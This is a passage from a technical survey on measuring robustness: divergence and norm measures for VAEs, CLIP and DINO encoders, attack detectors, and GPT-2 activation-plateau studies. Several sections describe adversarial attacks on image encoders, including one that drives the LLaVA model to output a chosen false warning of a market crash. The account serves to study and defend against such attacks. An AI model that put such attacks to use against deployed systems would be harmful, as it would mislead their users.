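With constant standard deviations, G_KS gives the most weight to the largest shift of the mean, while KL gives the most weight to the largest shift relative to σ. In this example, the first mean moves ten times as far as the second, but its standard deviation is 100 times as large. The Wasserstein matrix therefore weights the first input 100 times as heavily as the second, and KL does the reverse. If all the standard deviations are equal and don't change with the input, the matrices are proportional and give the most weight to the same direction.

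Neither is the right choice in every case. Multiplying all the codes by 10 and compensating in the decoder makes the eigenvalues of G_KS 100 times as large, although the VAE still reconstructs the same images. This rescaling doesn't change KL, but KL depends on σ, so it is high when the encoder understates its uncertainty. The decoder's response determines which direction damages the image more.

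Khan and Storkey show that a single step along the leading eigenvector of G_KS can noticeably change the reconstructions of digits, clothing and faces. They then use the eigenvalues to define two robustness scores, the spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue) and an entropy, −Σ λ ln λ. They interpret low entropy as a sign that the encoder is about equally sensitive in all directions.

They trained 50 β-VAEs on MNIST and 50 on Fashion MNIST, with β ranging from 0.01 to 10. Both scores fell as β rose. The fall in spectral radius means that a small step moves the code less far, which they confirmed by measuring the distances. Growing noise in the code could explain a fall in KL, but it can't explain this one, because their matrix doesn't divide by the variance. A shrinking scale of the codes could explain it, since a stronger KL term pulls all the means closer to zero.

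The entropy result does not support the paper's interpretation. Eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.46, while 0.2 and 0 give 0.32, so the less equal pair has the lower entropy for the same total. Shrinking both eigenvalues from 0.1 to 0.01 also lowers the entropy, to 0.09, without making them any more equal. The fall in entropy may just reflect smaller eigenvalues overall.

The reconstructions provide more direct evidence. The researchers moved test images along the five leading eigenvectors and measured the squared error between the original image and the reconstruction. When β was higher, the step had to be larger to change this error substantially. The scale of the codes does not affect this comparison because it uses the reconstructed image, but a high β also makes the reconstructions of clean images blurrier.

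Mixup, which was tried as a way to avoid the blur, trains the VAE on blends of two images and requires the code of each blend to match the same blend of the two images' codes. This fills in gaps between codes where the decoder would otherwise have had no training. Mixup lowered the spectral radius on both datasets.

Khan and Storkey also describe a version of their matrix that includes the decoder's derivatives. It measures a small step by the squared L2 change in the reconstructed image, so rescaling the codes does not affect this measurement. In their experiments, this version had a larger spectral radius than the one based on the encoder alone.

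## Image encoders that output a vector: CLIP and self-supervised models

A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution, so we can compute the KL divergence between two of its outputs directly. CLIP and DINO, two widely used families of image encoders, output an embedding vector rather than a distribution. To compute a KL divergence between two embeddings, we first have to turn each one into a distribution, and the result depends on how we do it.

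OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder on 400 million images with accompanying text, so that an image and its description receive similar embeddings. Meta trained DINO to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image. This training is self-supervised, which means it uses no labels or text. Other programs use the embeddings from these models to classify images, estimate depth or answer questions about an image.

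### Turning an embedding into a distribution

The usual way to get class probabilities from CLIP is to write a text prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a cat". Each class's score is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and the prompt's embedding (their cosine similarity). A softmax over the scores gives the probabilities.

The temperature of this softmax strongly affects the divergence. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 to two prompts, and an attack reverses them. The divergence is 0.00125 nats at a temperature of 1 and 4.93 nats at 0.01, nearly 4,000 times as much. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so a softmax at a temperature of 1 can barely separate the classes. With 1,000 prompts, the highest probability it could give any class is about 0.7%.

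The measured change also depends on the list of prompts. If two embeddings have the same length and differ only in directions perpendicular to every prompt's embedding, they give identical probabilities. An embedding has hundreds of coordinates, so a short list of prompts leaves most directions unmeasured. For example, a change to the embedding may have no effect on the probabilities for a list of dog breeds but a large effect on those for a list of weather conditions.

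A second way, which needs no text, applies a softmax to the embedding's coordinates, so that they are positive and sum to 1, and treats each coordinate as if it were an outcome. The resulting KL divergence depends on the choice of axes. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a divergence of 0.46 nats after a softmax. Rotating both by 45 degrees preserves the angle and distance between them but reduces the divergence to 0.23 nats.

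We can also compare embeddings by L2 distance or cosine similarity instead of using KL divergence. Squared L2 distance is proportional to the KL divergence between two Gaussians centred on the embeddings with the same standard deviation in every coordinate, so when we use it we assume that a shift of a given length matters equally in every direction. For vectors of length 1, the squared L2 distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures rank perturbations identically. For other vectors they can disagree, because cosine similarity ignores length.

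### Attacking the embedding directly

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested how well an attack on the embedding predicts damage to the tasks that use it. Their attack maximises the L2 distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It starts from random noise and takes 20 steps of projected gradient descent. It needs no labels and doesn't depend on the task.

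They trained a linear layer on top of each frozen encoder for three kinds of task: classifying images, segmenting them (assigning a class to every pixel) and estimating the depth of every pixel. They then compared the embedding attack with attacks that maximise each task's own loss.

The table shows part of their results for one DINO encoder, before and after fine-tuning with DeACL. This defence keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the original encoder's and pulls the embeddings of attacked images towards those of the clean images. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions and has a maximum of 1.

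| Task and dataset | Encoder | No attack | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Original | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | DeACL | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy, STL10 | Original | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy, STL10 | DeACL | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | Original | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | DeACL | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
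| Depth error, NYU-Depth | Original | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth | DeACL | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

On the original encoder, the embedding attack was about as damaging as the task attacks in classification and segmentation. It was less damaging than the depth attack in depth estimation, and the gap was wider for the newer DINOv2 encoders. On one of them, the embedding attack raised the depth error from 0.46 to 1.29, while the depth attack raised it to 2.74.

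After the DeACL defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73% under the embedding attack but 2% under the task attack, with the same pixel budget. The defence would appear to have worked if it were tested only with the embedding attack.

Suppose, for example, that an embedding has two coordinates, and the classifier changes its label when the first falls by 1. An attacker can lower the first coordinate by 1.5 or move the second by 3. The embedding attack moves the second because that shift is longer, and the label stays the same. The task attack lowers the first, which changes the label. Before the defence, when every shift was much larger, even a shift in a poorly chosen direction might have changed the label.

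Kowalczuk and colleagues instead point to a mismatch between datasets. DeACL's developers had reported robustness to task attacks, but they trained, fine-tuned and tested on CIFAR-10. Kowalczuk and colleagues used encoders trained and fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the only clear gain against a task attack came on STL10, whose images come from ImageNet. The mismatch may well weaken the defence, but it does not explain why the same encoder resisted the embedding attack on CIFAR-10. Measuring how far the task attack moved the embedding would help. If it moved the embedding less than the embedding attack did, that would support the explanation based on direction. If it moved the embedding further, the embedding attack must have missed the largest shift.

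### Protecting the prompts or the embedding

Two methods of making CLIP robust differ in exactly what they protect. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked ImageNet images, using the ordinary classification loss on the softmax over ImageNet's class prompts. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, propose FARE, which uses no prompts or labels. Its loss for an image x is

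max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², over all δ within the L-infinity budget,

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. Training uses only the ImageNet prompts, so it can distort an image's similarity to any other text. The loss also depends only on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change that length arbitrarily. This is a problem for models like LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images and uses the embeddings at their original length.

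FARE avoids both problems because a small L2 shift in the embedding limits the change in output for every prompt. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine between an image and any text changes by at most 2/‖φ₀(x)‖ times the L2 shift. If no cosine changes by more than c, then no log-probability changes by more than 2c/T at temperature T, so the KL divergence is at most 2c/T for any list of prompts. A small KL divergence for one list does not guarantee a small L2 shift, because the embedding can move a long way without changing that list's probabilities.

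They measured the squared L2 distance from the original clean embedding on 500 ImageNet images, without an attack and with an attack budget of 4/255. The next table shows these distances alongside classification accuracy on ImageNet and 13 other datasets at the same attack budget.

| Encoder (training budget) | Distance, clean | Distance, attacked | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
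|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 236.9 | 301.9 | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 32.7 | 103.9 | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 292.7 | 335.0 | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 47.6 | 81.9 | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

FARE keeps embeddings much closer to the original than TeCoA does, and preserves more of CLIP's accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet when there is no attack. But the embedding distance under attack doesn't predict accuracy under attack. With a training budget of 2/255, TeCoA's distance is about three times FARE's, yet TeCoA is more accurate under attack on both ImageNet and the other datasets.

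Part of the reason is that the attacked distance includes the shift from training. At the larger training budget, fine-tuning alone moves TeCoA's embeddings by 292.7, and the attack adds only 42.3, compared with 34.3 for FARE. Most of TeCoA's distance therefore comes from fine-tuning, and a classifier can tolerate that shift if the image embeddings stay close to the right prompts.

The preserved embedding is more useful in LLaVA, whose other parts were trained on the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only the encoder and averaged LLaVA's scores over four captioning and question-answering datasets. Without an attack, the average was 76.2 with the original encoder, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the averages fell to 1.0, 26.3 and 24.0, respectively.

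They also used a 10,000-step attack to try to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as a false warning that financial markets were crashing. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder at both 2/255 and 4/255, but never succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255. With only 500 steps at 2/255, it succeeded against the original encoder 59.3% of the time, so a short attack would have overstated that encoder's robustness.

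### KoALA: comparing two labels

In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) use the softmax over coordinates to build an attack detector. They compute a centre for each class, either from the average embedding of training images or, for CLIP, from a text prompt. The detector finds the centre nearest to the input's embedding p in two ways and flags the input if the two results belong to different classes.

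The first label is the class whose centre c minimises KL(c ‖ p). The second is the class whose centre minimises the number of coordinates in which |cᵢ − pᵢ| is larger than τ times its average over all coordinates. Li and Shoukry call this number an L0 distance, and τ is usually 0.75. They argue that an attacker with limited energy can change many coordinates a little, which KL detects, or a few coordinates a lot, which L0 detects, but cannot evade both measures with one perturbation.

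Their L0 distance measures how evenly a difference is spread, not its size. Take an embedding of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and two class centres, A at (0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24) and B at (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). The KL divergence is 0.0008 nats for A and 0.20 nats for B, so the KL label is A. The four differences from A are equal in size, so each exceeds 0.75 times their average and the L0 distance is 4. Only one difference from B exceeds 0.75 times the average, so the L0 distance is 1 and the L0 label is B. Because the two labels disagree, the detector would flag this embedding as an attack, although it lies almost exactly on the centre of A.

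Fine-tuning is therefore essential. Li and Shoukry train the encoder on clean images to bring each one close to its class centre under both measures. This raised the share of clean images that passed the detector with the correct label from 5.26% to 74.48% on a ResNet-18, and from 2.40% to 70.88% on CLIP.

Their proof that the detector works rests on four assumptions:

- The coordinates of every embedding and class centre are positive and sum to 1.
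- The perturbation of the embedding has a limited norm.
- No coordinate changes by more than 3/16 of its clean value.
- Both measures give the correct label on the clean image.

Let p be the clean embedding, δ its perturbation (here a change to the embedding, not the pixels), c the correct class centre and ĉ the centre of the wrong class. To change the KL label, the attack must satisfy

Σ (ĉᵢ − cᵢ) δᵢ / pᵢ > KL(ĉ ‖ p) − KL(c ‖ p).

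The right-hand side is the margin by which the correct class wins before the attack. On the left, each δᵢ is divided by pᵢ, so the same change has more effect on a small coordinate. With c = (0.6, 0.4), ĉ = (0.4, 0.6) and p = (0.55, 0.45), the margin is 0.040 nats. By the formula, the attacker must move more than 0.0497 from the first coordinate to the second. The exact answer is 0.05, where p reaches the midpoint.

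The condition comes from replacing ln(1 + δᵢ/pᵢ) with δᵢ/pᵢ. The higher-order terms this drops can make an attack easier, because they are multiplied by ĉᵢ − cᵢ, which can be negative. The proof treats them as if they could only make it harder. If a coordinate falls by the full 3/16 of its value, its logarithm falls by 0.208, not the 0.1875 that the approximation gives. The condition is therefore a first-order approximation, and an attack that narrowly fails it could still succeed.

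The second half of the proof shows that changing the L0 label uses up some of the limited norm. If the class centres are far enough apart in at least one coordinate, too little of the norm remains to satisfy the KL condition. But the proof uses a value of τ chosen for the particular image, while the default detector uses the same τ for every image.

Li and Shoukry tested the detector against projected gradient descent attacks at 2/255, separating images that met the theorem's conditions from those that did not. They counted an attack as handled if the detector flagged it or still gave the correct label.

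| Encoder and dataset | Meets conditions | Images | Attacks handled | Clean images flagged or mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 3,345 | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | No | 1,655 | 42% | 16% |
| CLIP, Tiny-ImageNet | Yes | 510 | 100% | 0% |
| CLIP, Tiny-ImageNet | No | 4,490 | 84% | 49% |

The first and third rows have no errors on clean images because the fourth assumption admits only images that both measures classify correctly. The theorem covers two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images but only a tenth of those in the CLIP test. Over the whole CLIP test, the detector flagged or mislabelled 44% of clean images.

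On a stricter measure, which includes only images the detector accepted before the attack, the ResNet-18 detector flagged 64% of projected gradient descent attacks at 2/255. KoALA⁺, a version that appends a code for each class to the embedding, flagged 71%. The paper's abstract gives a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94 for CLIP, but in the results the two figures come from different versions of the detector.

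The version with a recall of 0.94 adds a third label based on cosine similarity, and it flags more attacks on CLIP because its labels are easier to disrupt. Li and Shoukry explain that the attack pushes embeddings into a region where all three labels are close to random guesses, so they rarely agree. A high detection rate can therefore result from a less robust encoder.

### Attacked images that look stable

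Another way to look for an attack is to add random noise to the input and see how far the embedding moves. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured this as

‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where f is CLIP's image encoder and n is uniform noise. They averaged the ratio over 100 images and compared clean images with ones attacked by projected gradient descent.

With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value, the attacked images moved less than the clean ones. Their ratio rose disproportionately only when the noise was stronger. Xing and colleagues call the smaller movement false stability and suggest that the attack traps the image in a region where the encoder's output hardly varies. They note that an earlier study by Wu and colleagues found attacked images more sensitive to small noise than clean ones. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues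 designed their defence for adversarially trained networks, while Xing and colleagues used the original CLIP.

False stability is a problem for any robustness measure taken around a single point, including the largest eigenvalue λ₁ of the Fisher matrix. An attacker may already have altered an image that has a low value. The spectral detector of Zhao and colleagues relied on attacked images having larger eigenvalues. Larger eigenvalues are plausible for attacks that stop just past a decision boundary, but the attacks on CLIP kept increasing the loss for as long as the budget allowed. Softmax saturation can't be the cause of the false stability in CLIP, because the ratio compares embeddings before any softmax.

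The ratio depends on the length of the embedding because it divides by ‖f(x)‖. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which CLIP embeddings grew longer as images became noisier. If attacks also lengthen embeddings, the ratio would fall even if the embedding moved just as far. Reporting the numerator separately would show whether a lower ratio came from a longer embedding or a smaller movement.

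Xing and colleagues base a defence on false stability. If random noise of up to 4/255 moves an image's embedding by less than 20% of its length, they treat the image as suspicious and perturb it again, this time to maximise the L2 distance from its current embedding. The defender thus uses the embedding attack to push the image out of the region where the attacker left it. Two steps within a budget of 4/255 consistently improved accuracy on attacked images across 16 datasets. An embedding that barely responds to random noise can therefore still move usefully under a perturbation optimised to move it.

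### Measuring a whole set of changes

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, compare the embeddings of many altered versions of one image. They study ordinary edits, such as compression, blurring and changes in brightness, rather than attacks. They scale all embeddings to length 1 and require a robustness score to have five properties:

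- It lies between 0 and 1, where a higher score means less robust.
- It never falls when the set of edits grows.
- It is 0 if every edited version has the same embedding as the original.
- It is 1 if the embeddings of some of the versions sum to zero, which they take to mean that the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions.
- It does not change if we rotate the embedding space.

The KL divergence between softmaxed coordinates fails the last property because it depends on the axes.

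Liu and colleagues test three scores. The cosine score is (1 − s)/2, where s is the smallest cosine similarity between any two versions. The Euclidean score is half the largest L2 distance between any two versions, and it equals the square root of the cosine score. The third score, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

The cosine and Euclidean scores fail the fourth property because they depend only on the two embeddings that are furthest apart. Three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle sum to zero, so the score should be 1. But the cosine between any two of them is −0.5, so the cosine score is 0.75 and the Euclidean score is 0.87. The smallest ball that holds all three has a radius of 1, as the property requires.

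The practical difference is small, because by Jung's theorem in geometry, DivergenceRadius is always between 1 and √2 times the Euclidean score. For two embeddings, such as those of a clean image and one attacked version, the scores are equal. Liu and colleagues also kept the cosine score in their experiments, because none of the edits they tested produced the extreme case where it fails.

They tested six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders with nine kinds of edit. Both scores showed that the encoders were generally not robust and that vision transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar size. The scores also predicted how much performance dropped on tasks that use the embeddings, since average classification accuracy and depth error changed roughly linearly with them. The DeACL results show that such a relationship can fail to hold when an attacker chooses the perturbation to suit the task.

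### Embedding shift and attack budget

Krakover and colleagues attacked image classifiers other than CLIP, then passed the attacked images through CLIP. They measured the L2 distance between the centre of the attacked images' embeddings and the centre of the clean images' embeddings. This distance grew steadily with the attack budget.

In this setting, perturbations with a larger input norm shift the embedding more on average. The attacker wasn't trying to move CLIP's embedding, so the shift depends largely on how much the image has changed. The average can hide individual images for which a larger perturbation causes a smaller shift.

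A simple detector based on this shift measures how far an image's embedding is from the point towards which attacked images move. On Tiny-ImageNet, its AUC was 93.9% for the fast gradient sign method and 89.2% for projected gradient descent, both with a budget of 8/255. It was only about 66% for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Both of these attacks search for a small L2 perturbation, so they probably shift the embedding less.

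Krakover and colleagues then built A4D, a detector that again uses text prompts. It compares an image's embedding with ten prompts that describe tampering, such as "An image with noise", and combines the similarities into one weighted score. It learns the weights from 200 clean images by finding the combination of similarities that varies most across those images, so it needs neither attacked images nor access to the classifier under attack. They report that it had the best average result on three of the four classifiers they tested and the second best on the fourth.

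The choice of prompts matters here too. Krakover and colleagues show two prompts that clearly separate clean images from most kinds of attacked ones, and a third with a similar meaning that separates them poorly.

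## Changes of equal length inside GPT-2

An attacker's search determines both the length and the direction of a perturbation, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the divergence. Several studies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, separate the two by fixing the L2 length of a change and varying its direction. They measure the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) with and without the change.

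The researchers in these studies change an internal activation and keep the text the same, and there is no attacker. They mostly use GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Changing the vector just before layer 6 changes the input to the remaining layers, so we can treat those layers as the network and the vector as x.

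The natural way to judge the size of a change to an activation is to compare it with the distance between the activations of unrelated pieces of text. We can't define a small change as one that people fail to notice, because people don't look at activations. The scale of these vectors is as arbitrary as that of the word embeddings that SMART perturbs, but this doesn't matter as long as we compare changes at the same layer of the same model.

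### Reconstructions and random vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each vector, called a feature, stands for one concept the model uses.

An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee measured the effect of these errors by replacing activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, over 2 million tokens of text. He also replaced each activation with a random vector at the same L2 distance from the original. The reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the errors pathological because an autoencoder that had learned the features the model uses should make errors with little effect on its output.

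Autoencoders of this kind tend to produce vectors that are too short, so Gurnee tested whether this explained the gap. Rescaling each original activation to the length of its reconstruction, without changing its direction, produced almost no divergence. Rescaling the reconstruction to the length of the original slightly increased the divergence. GPT-2 normalises the vector before each layer processes it, which is probably why its length matters so little.

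The main test replaced the activations of all tokens at once, so the autoencoder's errors might also have reinforced one another. Unlike random errors, they may not be independent from token to token. Gurnee therefore replaced only the activation at position 32 in each of 16,000 texts. All the divergences were smaller, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as the random vector at that token and the next, with one exception in the last layer.

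The gap varied widely between tokens. Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors at the same distance. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, while others did far more. The gap also depended on what the autoencoder was reconstructing. For the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

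### Choosing a fair random direction

Gurnee suspected that the random vectors might be an unfair comparison. They were isotropic (every direction was equally likely), whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Gurnee gave the example of a 1,000-dimensional space where real activations occupy only 500 dimensions and the other 500 have no effect on the model. About half the squared length of an isotropic change would then be in those other 500 dimensions.

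If the divergence grows with the square of the length, as in the Fisher approximation, this halves the divergence. A ratio of 4.5 would then require about 78% of the dimensions to have no effect on the output and the rest to have equal effects. If the divergence grows faster than the square, a smaller share of dimensions without effect is enough. If it grows with the fourth power, for example, half of them gives a ratio of 4.

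In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* reported that isotropic directions behaved very differently from more realistic ones. They drew synthetic activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving the original activation towards a synthetic one affected the output over a much shorter distance than moving it in an isotropic direction. Moving it towards another real activation affected the output over a still shorter distance, which they took as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to the directions of its own features.

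Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in both comparisons. To move from the original activation x towards a target t, we add a multiple of t − x, so we also subtract part of x. If x and t are equally long and perpendicular, half the squared length of the step comes from removing x. Removing part of x may do more damage than adding something new. They cite earlier work by Jack Lindsey, in which removing a feature from an activation had a much larger effect than doubling it.

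They therefore added two kinds of direction that leave x out. The table lists all five.

| Direction | How it is built | Subtracts the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Every direction equally likely | No |
| Synthetic difference | A synthetic activation minus the original | Yes |
| Real difference | Another real activation minus the original | Yes |
| Synthetic mixture | One synthetic activation minus another | No |
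| Real mixture | One unrelated real activation minus another | No |

They scaled each direction to lengths from 0 to 101 and added it to the residual stream just before layer 6, at every token position. The longest changes exceeded the average distance between two real activations there, which is 81.59. They averaged the divergence over about 2 million tokens, and got the same result when they repeated the comparison of the five directions on 15 million.

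At equal length, both difference directions changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures did, and the synthetic mixture changed it more than the isotropic direction did. The two mixtures had nearly the same effect. So the extra sensitivity towards real activations largely disappeared when the direction no longer included the original activation, and Heimersheim added a note to the July post saying he was now less confident in that result.

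Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test. The reconstructions again produced much more divergence than isotropic vectors at the same distance, but the mixtures generally produced a similar amount to the reconstructions. At layer 6, the reconstructions of several autoencoders had nearly the same average divergence as the synthetic mixture. At other layers the averages differed more, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write that the effect disappears under the new baseline, a stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results support.

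Gurnee's ratio was high largely because isotropic changes affect the output unusually little, so the better baseline removes most of the case against the autoencoder. L2 length is still not a good measure of effect, since an isotropic change and a mixture of the same length produce different divergences.

The Mahalanobis distance, the usual way to correct the norm for the covariance, would match the effect on the output even less well than L2 length does. It divides the change in each direction by how much real activations vary there. An isotropic change puts more of its length into directions where activations hardly vary, so it would count as longer than a mixture of the same L2 length, although it affects the output less.

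### Long errors that do little damage

Some autoencoders learn to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. The end-to-end autoencoders that Lee and Heimersheim tested minimise the KL divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities and its probabilities when it runs on the reconstruction. These autoencoders' errors are generally long in L2 but produce little divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors in the same direction, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. The divergence curve for ordinary autoencoders stayed close to that of the synthetic mixture.

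We should expect an autoencoder trained on KL to make errors that are long but have little effect on the model's predictions. It can leave out anything the later layers don't use, even if that contributes a lot to the length of the activation. A ranking by L2 error would therefore put it behind an ordinary autoencoder that disturbs the predictions more.

Lee and Heimersheim also added single features that were not active in the text. Features from all three types of autoencoder they tested changed the output more than isotropic directions of equal length. Among autoencoders that use about 30 features at a time, the purely end-to-end type had the features with the least effect. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these features are spread more evenly over all directions, which would make them more like isotropic vectors. Autoencoders that use fewer features at a time had features with larger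 effects, which exceeded the mixture baseline for some autoencoders but not others.

Length can still be a fair guide when the changes are of a similar kind. Engels and colleagues studied reconstruction errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They split each error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. When they put each part into the model separately, the prediction loss rose roughly in proportion to that part's size.

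### Activation plateaus

Curves like these generally start low and then rise suddenly. Heimersheim and Mendel call the flat part an activation plateau. They changed the residual stream at the last token of 10-token texts, near the beginning of GPT-2 small, and recorded the divergence as the change grew. The divergence barely moved at first around real activations, but rose immediately around synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance.

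In one version of the experiment, they rotated the activation towards a random target while keeping its length constant. The divergence hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. A typical activation at that layer has a length of about 56, so a 40-degree rotation changes it by about 38 in L2 norm. They give the typical distance between two activations as about 50, so the plateau covered a large part of the distance to an unrelated text's activation.

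Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus from a theory about how networks store concepts. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features cannot all be perpendicular and each active one produces a little noise in the others. To compute reliably, later layers would have to suppress this noise. A random change affects many features slightly, so it would be suppressed too, but a change concentrated on a few features could exceed the threshold for suppression. They warn that simpler explanations may fit as well, since the synthetic activations are unlike any that occurred in training.

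A plateau severely limits the second-order approximation of the divergence, as saturation does in a classifier. Suppose a change of length 5 produces a divergence of 0.0005 nats. The approximation grows with the square of the length, so it gives 0.032 nats at length 40. Heimersheim and Mendel count an activation as having left its plateau when the divergence reaches 0.5 nats. If the actual divergence has reached that level at length 40, the approximation is too low by a factor of about 16.

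The same problem affects any comparison of directions. A direction with slightly more divergence close to x is not necessarily the first to leave the plateau. At a fixed length, the largest difference in output may depend on which changes have already crossed the plateau's edge.

### Why a later study measured L2 at the last layer

KL divergence can make a plateau appear where there is none. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) changed the activation after the final layer, just before the model turns it into scores for the next token. The KL curve still looked like a step, even though no later layers could correct the change and the scores depend almost linearly on the activation.

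The second-order approximation explains at least the flat start, which every smooth KL curve has. If the scores move steadily in one direction, their L2 shift a tenth of the way along is a tenth of its final value, but a divergence that grows with the square of that shift is only a hundredth of its final value.

Giglemiani and colleagues therefore measured the L2 distance between the normal and changed activations after the last layer, and kept the KL results for an appendix. With this measure, the curve before the sharp rise is a straight line with a shallow slope instead of a flat one. The sharp rise remains, so KL alone does not explain the plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison also supports this. They measured KL around both real and synthetic activations and found a plateau only around the real ones.

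L2 distance at the last layer treats all directions there alike, including any that hardly affect the next-token probabilities. It also ignores the softmax, which is part of how the model produces its output. L2 distance is the better measure for finding out whether the layers suppress a change, but KL shows whether the prediction changed.

Giglemiani and colleagues found where the L2 curve was steepest for 1,000 changes of each kind. The average length at that point was about 21 for changes towards real activations and about 26 for changes towards synthetic ones. A change of length 23 had therefore typically passed the steepest point if it was towards a real activation, but not if it was towards a synthetic one. Both directions are calculated by subtracting the original activation, so Lee and Heimersheim's criticism applies here too.

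They also tried to build artificial activations from autoencoder features. When they matched how often each feature occurs and the angles between them, moving towards these activations affected the output almost as early as moving towards real ones. But the artificial activations had much weaker plateaus around them, so they were less stable than real activations as starting points.

### Larger models

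In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They moved gradually from the activation of one text to that of another and measured the L2 change at the last layer. In models with random weights, this change grew nearly linearly. It became more step-like with training and with model size, and for pairs of texts with different continuations, the sharp jump came about halfway between the two activations.

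*Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, a 2025 study of GPT-2 Large, traced the flattening to the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Holding the outputs of these blocks constant removed the plateaus completely, while doing the same to the attention blocks made little difference. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them steeper, and the derivatives of the MLP blocks were largest at that boundary. This mechanism differs from saturation in a classifier's softmax, although both make the output look insensitive near x.

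In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether perturbations in some directions leave the plateau sooner than in others, using six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations to keep their length constant and found that sensitivity, measured by KL, differed by up to a factor of about 70 between directions. The models included Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their own findings.

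They also asked whether a quadratic form can describe these differences. Let v be the change, and let f₁, f₂, … be the directions of the features, with weights wᵢ. They modelled the effect as an increasing function of

Σ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|ᵖ.

With p = 2, this is a quadratic form like δᵀG(x)δ. It has at most one eigenvector per dimension of the activation, so it cannot single out the larger number of features that superposition requires. With p above 2, a change along one feature has more effect than a change of the same length that mixes two features, if the model is equally sensitive to both.

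For directions built from contrasting texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", the median p was 2.30. It was 2.02 both for isotropic directions and for averaged differences between randomly paired activations. These averaged differences are a demanding baseline because, like Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures, they share the covariance of real activations. The pattern also held with KL instead of L2.

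The departure from a quadratic form is small, however. For two equally sensitive features, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a change along one feature to have the same effect. At p = 2.30, the mixture has to be only about 5% longer. The disagreement between norm and KL is due far more to the large differences in sensitivity between individual directions, which a quadratic form can describe. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect a higher p for the model's true features, because the directions they used only approximate those features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, for which the mixture has to be 12% to 15% longer.

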